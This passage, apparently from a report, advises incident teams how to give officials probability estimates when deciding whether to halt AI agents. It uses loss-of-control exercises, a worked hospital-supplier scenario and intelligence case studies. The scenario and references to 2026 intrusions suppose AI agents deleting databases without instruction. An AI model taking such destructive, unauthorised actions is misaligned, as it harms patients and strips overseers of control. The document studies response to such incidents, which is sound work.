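The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, used a scenario closer to the incidents of 2026. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise held on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later reports added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Teams played US agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's.

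Attribution became harder as the scenario went on, which is realistic. Signs of foreign interference could mean a person had caused the loss of control, or that a foreign government was taking advantage of it. The teams debated how to verify the intelligence, how to contain the system and what response would be proportionate. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The institute's account omits the teams' decisions, so readers can't use it to judge how ambiguity affected them.

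The institute ran a second exercise in June and has drawn two conclusions from the pair. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the exercises revealed a gap in knowledge and perception about what a loss of control could lead to. The institute had held them to test its working group's impression that policymakers knew much less about the subject than laboratories and researchers did. Watching people struggle with a scenario is reasonable evidence for that impression, although observers who expect a gap may notice it more readily. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), published after the summer's intrusions, adds that the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI models could do. OpenAI's missed warnings are much better evidence of poor monitoring, because an exercise can reveal that nobody knows whom to call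 but can't measure how well a real laboratory monitors its agents.

WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) describes the first federal exercise with private companies on AI security incidents, which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, held on 13 June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours working through how their organisations would share information after an attack involving an AI system. Two years later, OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the July intrusion by sharing and comparing their findings.

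Other exercises suggest that decisions can be hard even when the cause is known. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants in three sessions knew that criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, but still had trouble deciding when the attacks amounted to a national crisis. The government in the scenario had also publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure. A government in that position would have a motive to treat any doubt about the cause as a reason to wait.

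## Writing a provisional judgment for officials considering a halt

An official deciding whether to halt AI systems needs to know how likely each cause is, how much those probabilities could change and by when, and what harm waiting would do. Analysts can supply the probabilities and say when better evidence should arrive. The people who run the affected services can estimate the harm, and the official makes the decision.

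A day after the invented prescription company's database disappeared, the investigators used Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability of each cause: 49 per cent for autonomous AI, 49 per cent for a human attacker and 2 per cent for a fault. A health ministry official was waiting to hear from them before deciding whether to halt the supplier's agents everywhere.

### When a halt is worth its cost

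Suppose a halt would avert $600 million in losses if autonomous AI is the cause, and nothing otherwise. It is then worthwhile, on average, when:

> probability of autonomous AI > cost of the halt ÷ loss averted if autonomous AI is the cause

If hospital staff can do the agents' work by hand for a few days, the halt might cost $50 million, and it is worthwhile if the probability is above about 8 per cent (50 ÷ 600). If hospitals would have to cancel operations, it might cost $400 million, and the threshold rises to about 67 per cent. At a probability of 49 per cent, the official should order the halt if it would cost $50 million but not, on present evidence, if it would cost $400 million.

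The analysts don't need to know how much damage a halt would do or prevent. An official who hears "49 per cent" can ask the hospitals whether a halt would do more or less than 49 per cent of the damage it would prevent. A rough answer is often enough. For the less damaging halt, the analysts' estimate could be 40 percentage points too high and the decision would still be right.

Officials should scrutinise the $600 million as closely as the 49 per cent. A halt might fail because some systems stay connected, or because the agent responsible belongs to another supplier. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of working, it averts $300 million on average when autonomous AI is the cause. The threshold for the cheaper halt then doubles to 17 per cent, and the $400 million halt is never worthwhile.

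The simple formula ignores the possibility that a halt might also help if a person is directing the supplier's agents. The investigators put the chance that a person used an agent at 44 per cent. If a halt would avert $250 million in that case, it would avert $404 million on average (0.49 × 600 + 0.44 × 250), and even the expensive halt is only just worthwhile. The official therefore needs a probability for every cause, including those that seem to count against a halt.

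Officials who dislike putting patients' lives into dollars can instead set the threshold by dividing the number of patients a halt would endanger by the number it would protect. But they shouldn't borrow a threshold from a different decision. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst loss of control should make the subject a national security priority. That chance is a reason to prepare, but it would justify a halt only if the halt cost less than a twentieth of the loss it averted, or $30 million in this example.

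### When waiting is worth it

The supplier has promised the agents' full instructions within six hours. The investigators expect these to move the probability of autonomous AI from 49 per cent to either 90 or 10. Since the two results, weighted by their likelihood, must average 49, the chance of reaching 90 is 48.75 per cent.

The table shows the average net benefit of each choice, in millions of dollars. The last row assumes that damage continues during the six hours, so a later halt averts only $450 million.

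| | Halt costs 50 | Halt costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 244 | −106 |
| Never halt | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, with no further damage | 244 | 68 |
| Wait, while damage continues | 173 | 2 |

For the cheaper halt, both 90 and 10 per cent are above the 8 per cent threshold, so the official would order it whatever the instructions contained. Waiting therefore gains nothing, and loses $71 million if damage continues.

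For the expensive halt, only the 90 per cent result would justify going ahead. The halt would then be worth $140 million on average (0.9 × 600 − 400). The chance of getting that result is 48.75 per cent, so waiting for it is worth about $68 million. If the delay cuts the averted loss from $600 million to $450 million, a halt at 90 per cent is worth only $5 million, and waiting is worth about $2 million.

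A more accurate investigation is not always more useful. According to *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), which concerns software agents whose plans have gone wrong, diagnosis has value only when the possible situations call for different decisions. Greater uncertainty can even make diagnosis less valuable, if the current choice is right for all the added possibilities.

Officials can also calculate the most that any evidence could be worth. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) applies this method to alarms that restart failing AI agents, using the gain from a perfect alarm as the limit. An instant and certain answer about the cause would be worth $98 million to an official considering the expensive halt (0.49 × 200). For the cheaper halt, it would be worth about $26 million, because it would save $50 million in the 51 per cent of cases where the halt was unnecessary.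 If waiting would do more damage than the answer is worth, the official can decide without more evidence.

Doctors face the same problem when a test takes time or carries risks. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities for them. Below the lower one they should withhold treatment, above the higher one they should treat without testing, and only between the two should they test. Suppose the supplier's records would point to autonomous AI in 90 per cent of cases in which it was the cause and in 10 per cent of other cases, which is roughly what it takes to move 49 per cent to 90 or 10. The official should then wait only if the current probability lies in these ranges:

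| | Waiting does no damage | Waiting cuts the averted loss to $450 million |
|---|---|---|
| Halt costs $50 million | 1–45% | 1–19% |
| Halt costs $400 million | 18–95% | 47–70% |

An official can also halt the agents for six hours and then decide again, continuing the halt if the result is 90 per cent and lifting it if the result is 10 per cent. If the $400 million cost is spread evenly over a three-day halt, the first six hours cost about $33 million. Even if the brief halt prevents nothing in the cases where the official lifts it, this option is worth about $51 million on average, compared with $2 million for waiting with the agents running. Stopping and restarting hospital systems may make the first six hours unusually expensive, but the short halt remains the better choice as long as those hours cost less than about $128 million.

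### What low confidence adds

The investigators have low confidence in the 49 per cent estimate, mainly because they haven't seen the agents' instructions. Low confidence alone is no reason to act or to wait. Given the same estimate and confidence for both halts, the official should order the cheaper one at once and, if no damage is being done, wait before deciding on the expensive one. If the supplier had deleted the instructions, confidence would be just as low, but the official would have nothing to wait for.

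Two presidents' decisions fit this reasoning. In 2007, intelligence agencies told George W. Bush, with low confidence, that a Syrian reactor was almost certainly part of a weapons programme, and he chose not to strike it. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so there was little risk in studying it further. Barack Obama ordered the Abbottabad raid on lower odds that bin Laden was there. He had asked for more ways to collect evidence in autumn 2010, but by the following spring the agencies had run out of them, and each week of delay gave the residents another chance to leave.

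Low confidence did matter to Bush in another way, because, by Hayden's account, he thought it would make a pre-emptive strike hard to justify. An official who halts a hospital's systems will also have to defend the decision to people whose treatment it disrupted. The official can reasonably argue that the evidence was poor but the harm from a day's halt was small compared with the risk, if they have figures to show it.

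Officials may want to wait even when they shouldn't. *Weighing waiting* (Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues, 2007) discusses earlier findings that people put off decisions to get information that would not have changed their choice. In the experiments in *Reasonable reasons for waiting*, many people chose to wait even when waiting brought no information. That paper is less critical of waiting than earlier work was, and an official may well have good reasons to pause, such as checking that hospitals can cope. Wanting to see the next set of logs is a different reason, which analysts can test by asking what the official would do after each possible result.

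### A bad message and a better one

Tired investigators might send something like this:

> Based on initial forensics, we judge with low confidence that a rogue AI may have been behind this attack, but we cannot rule out a sophisticated threat actor. Given the stakes, we advise an immediate precautionary halt. We are still investigating and will update you.

The first sentence mixes confidence with likelihood, which ICD 203 forbids. "Possibly" could mean almost any likelihood, and "cannot be ruled out" is true of any explanation with a chance above zero. Calling the incident an "attack" implies that it was not a fault, a possibility the message never mentions. The investigators recommend a halt without knowing what losses it would cause. The official can't tell whether "in due course" means an hour or a week.

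Here is the same team's judgment at 01:00 on Tuesday, rewritten:

> There is a roughly even chance (49 per cent) that an AI agent deleted the database without anyone telling it to, and the same chance that a person intended the deletion and very likely used an agent. There is almost no chance (2 per cent) that a fault caused it. We have low confidence in these judgments because the intruder could have altered the logs and we have not seen the agents' instructions. We expect the supplier to send the instructions by 07:00. If they include an order to delete the database, the chance that an agent acted without being told to would fall to about 10 per cent. If the record is complete and contains no such order, that chance would rise to about 90 per cent. We will report again at 07:30, or sooner if our view changes.

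All the likelihood terms come from one of the two sets in ICD 203. Each percentage that affects the decision appears next to its term, because readers in experiments often misunderstood the words alone. The reasons for low confidence are specific enough for the official to ask whether another copy of the logs exists. The official also learns how much the estimate could change.

The message's limitations belong in its main text, even though moving them to an annex would shorten it. In 1975 Anthony Cordesman, a Pentagon official who evaluated intelligence reports, complained that agencies were moving limitations to annexes, according to Marchio. Even the limitations they listed were often buried in the text or appeared only in footnotes. In the following year's trial, DIA's readers said they found expressions of uncertainty most useful in current intelligence, which covers events as they happen.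 This gives some support for keeping them in an incident message, though few readers answered the survey.

If there is time for only one sentence on the phone, the analyst could say, "It's about fifty-fifty between an agent acting alone and a person, and we should know much more by seven." This leaves out the small chance of a fault and the reasons for low confidence, but it tells the official the two things they need most, which are the rough odds and when the analyst expects to know more.

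A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief objects that nobody can judge human behaviour to within five percentage points, and reports that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments the writer has handled used the ICD 203 framework. The objection to false precision is reasonable, since nobody at the prescription company could justify choosing 49 per cent over 46. But a figure can be useful without being that exact, because the official only needs to know whether it is above or below the threshold. The official could still make that comparison if "about 50" replaced 49, but not if "possible" did.

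### One agreed view or recorded dissent

A team that gives an official one agreed answer can hide the most useful thing it knows, which is where its members disagree. The team may still present a single view, because officials under pressure usually prefer one answer and arguing in front of a minister may look incompetent. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who recommended asking advisers for percentages partly because percentages expose disagreements that shared wording conceals.

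US agencies recorded a split of this kind in January 2025 over "Havana syndrome", a set of unexplained symptoms among American diplomats and other officials. Five agencies thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign power had used a new kind of weapon on them. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence now split on possible ‘Havana Syndrome’ cause* reports two other judgments, both made with low confidence. One agency now saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign power had used such a weapon in a small number of cases. Another saw a roughly even chance that such a weapon existed, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported events.

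The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) handled the change well in some respects. It explained that new reporting had led the two agencies to change their positions and that all the agencies considered most of the new intelligence consistent with their earlier judgments. The public reaction was still muddled. PBS News' headline, *U.S. intelligence finds no link between 'Havana syndrome' and foreign power* (2025), led with the majority view, while The Spokesman-Review's led with the split among the agencies. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Turner and Crawford Respond to Biden Administration Covering Up Truth* (2025), the committee's chairman called the assessment part of a cover-up.

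An intelligence official told reporters that the shift, from "unlikely with low confidence to roughly even chance with low confidence", was "subtle", but VOA reports that White House officials seemed to think it more significant. Nobody could tell from the wording who was right, because under ICD 203 the same change in terms could mean a rise from 44 to 46 per cent or from 20 to 55 per cent. Only the larger rise would be likely to change a decision.

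An incident team can help officials by giving its average estimate first, then the highest and lowest estimates with a reason for each. Suppose the prescription company's team averages 49 per cent, but one engineer says 75 per cent because she has seen the same agent delete files to clear an error. For the $400 million halt, her estimate is above the 67 per cent threshold and the team's average is below it, so her view belongs near the top of the message. For the $50 million halt, both estimates lead to the same decision, so the team can leave her reasons until the end.

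Officials tend to delay when analysts disagree, so the team should also say whether the evidence it is waiting for would settle the disagreement. If the engineer and her colleagues have read the same logs but trust them to different degrees, they may still disagree after another six hours.

### Shading an estimate to be safe

A wrong judgment could close hospitals or let an agent destroy more data, so analysts may be tempted to adjust their figure up or down, depending on which error they fear more. An analyst who believes that the chance of autonomous AI is 75 per cent might report 60 to avoid provoking a needless shutdown. The official then rejects the $400 million halt, which would have averted $50 million more in losses than it cost, on average. Another analyst believes the chance is 5 per cent but reports 10 because a second deletion would be terrible. The official then orders the $50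 million halt, which costs $20 million more than the losses it averts, on average.

Both analysts have counted the consequences twice, because the threshold already includes them. An analyst who fears a second deletion should instead tell the official how bad it would be and how soon it could happen. The official can then raise the estimate of the loss that a halt would avert and lower the threshold.

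It is less clear whether analysts should correct for a general tendency to be too sure or not sure enough. Friedman describes a long disagreement between the many political psychologists who think national security officials are overconfident and other scholars who think professional cultures that discourage risk-taking make them too cautious. His own finding that brief training reduced overconfidence suggests that overconfidence is the more common problem, at least in survey questions. If so, moving extreme estimates towards the middle would often improve them. But the team should base this adjustment on its record of past estimates and make it in the same way for every incident, regardless of which decision it would like the official to make.

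Senior officials can also put pressure on analysts. The CIA's review of the intelligence agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election criticised a compressed timeline and excessive involvement by agency heads. The director who published the review accused his predecessors of politicising the subject, which made its release a political event too. Both criticisms still apply to an incident team, which can't avoid the short timeline but can keep senior people out of the drafting. As a simple precaution, analysts can write down their figures before they hear which option the official favours.

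### First statements that outlive the evidence

In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small Illinois water district. A fusion centre, an office that shares information between local and federal agencies, reported that hackers from Russia had broken into the control system and sabotaged it. The intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) passed the claim on to Congress and the intelligence agencies.

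The cause was a fault. Investigators from another part of DHS reached Illinois a week after the intelligence report. According to a news article copied in Infowarrior's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*, they quickly ruled out a hack after speaking with a contractor whose name had appeared in the logs. Nobody seems to have asked him earlier. Senate investigators quoted by RFE/RL later found that the only fact the reports got right was that a pump had burned out.

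The false report kept circulating even then. Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump* describes how DHS publicly blamed the fusion centre, although its own intelligence office had spread the same story in private. DHS told the Senate investigators that this office did not make "analytical judgments" about the quality of its information. DHS also counted the report as a success because it had generated interest, according to ACLU's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’* (2012), and that measure of success gives an office little reason to issue a correction quickly.

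A provisional judgment about an AI agent could come to be treated as settled if people repeat the conclusion and leave out the doubts, as politicians did with the CIA's view of COVID-19. The percentage is harder to leave out when it is in the same sentence as the conclusion. Giving each message an expiry time also helps. If the 01:00 message is marked "do not use after 07:30", someone who finds it the next day knows to look for a newer one.

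The water pump case also suggests that, before sending the first message, the team should list the people whose names, accounts or agents appear in the logs and try to reach each of them. If the team hasn't reached all of them, it should say so in the message.

### Private briefing and public statement

The official may be told "49 per cent" in private and then have to face reporters, because a halt that closes pharmacies can't remain secret. The public will expect much more certainty from a government that names a culprit. SC Media's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* quotes Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, as saying that when the White House publicly blames someone for a cyberattack, "that's 100 percent" confidence. If people have come to expect that level of confidence, a minister who says "we think an AI agent did this" when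 the estimate is 49 per cent will mislead them, even if every word is defensible.

States vary widely in how they publicly attribute cyber operations. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 attributions by four countries, including 109 by the United States and six by Japan, and found that the channels and responsible offices differed between countries and over time. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, argue that public attribution involves many trade-offs, so no single rule will suit every case. Both studies concern attacks by people, usually on behalf of states. Publicly naming an AI agent can't deter or embarrass it, so one of the usual reasons for naming a culprit early doesn't apply.

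Publishing evidence can still help other companies, which may need to change leaked passwords or look for the same traces in their own logs. Hugging Face's notice about the July intrusion was useful in this way, even though the company wrongly assumed that a human attacker was behind the agents.

The ministry could therefore announce the halt, explain that it is a precaution, publish the technical traces and say that the cause is unknown. It should avoid the terms "rogue AI" and "cyberattack" until the evidence supports one of them. The public statement need not include every percentage, but it must not contradict the private message, which may leak.

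### Updates and corrections

Under ODNI's standards, recurring reports such as daily crisis reports must note any change in judgment, but analysts need not confirm that nothing has changed. During an incident, it is better to send the 07:30 message even if it contains only "no change, and the supplier has not replied", because an official who hears nothing can't tell whether the estimate is steady or the team is too busy to write. The team should also send an update early if its estimate crosses a threshold the official has named.

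Every update should give the old figure beside the new one and explain the difference. For example, "We now put autonomous AI at 90 per cent, up from 49, because the supplier's records contain no order to delete the database" is enough. If the team has reinterpreted old evidence, it should say that instead. A run of updates that all move the same way, such as 49, 55, 61 and 67 per cent, can happen by chance, but it is a warning sign that the team may be adjusting too little from its first estimate.

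A revision and a correction are different things. If the supplier's records arrive at 07:00 and the estimate drops from 49 per cent to 10, the earlier message was not a mistake, since it gave 10 as one of the two likely results. A correction is for something that the team got wrong when it wrote. Suppose that at 03:00 the investigators discover that the company had received a ransom demand before the first message went out, and that nobody had told them. Their calculation had assumed silence. With a demand in its place, the invented probabilities from the earlier calculation put a human attacker at 95 per cent and autonomous AI at 5:

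> This corrects our 01:00 message. We had assumed that nobody had demanded money, but the company received a ransom demand at 22:40 on Monday. It is now very likely (95 per cent, previously 49) that a person intended the deletion, and very unlikely (5 per cent, previously 49) that an agent acted without instructions. We have low confidence in these judgments because the sender has not yet proved that they had access to the database. Please tell anyone you gave the earlier figures to.

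The correction matters to the official because 5 per cent is below the 8 per cent threshold for even the less disruptive halt. An official who has already ordered that halt should ask whether the attacker is using the supplier's agents. If so, the halt may still be doing some good. Otherwise, the official should lift it. The team should send the correction to everyone who received the original, through the same channels, without waiting for the next scheduled update.

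Readers also need to know exactly what was wrong. In February 2026, CIA (2026) announced the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports from the past decade, after an outside board had reviewed hundreds, and its director spoke of a responsibility to "correct the record". The announcement named three of the reports and said they lacked independence, but it did not identify a factual error in any of them. Stabile's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* examined one of the three, found its analysis strong and concluded that the retraction was political. Whether or not that conclusion is right, readers of the announcement could not tell which claims in the reports to stop believing.

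Anthropic's September account of its own incidents was more useful, because Anthropic named the claim it was withdrawing and explained why the evidence had never been good enough. An incident team can do the same in a line or two. It should keep the original message on file with the correction attached, because otherwise nobody could check later how often the team's 49 per cent judgments proved correct.
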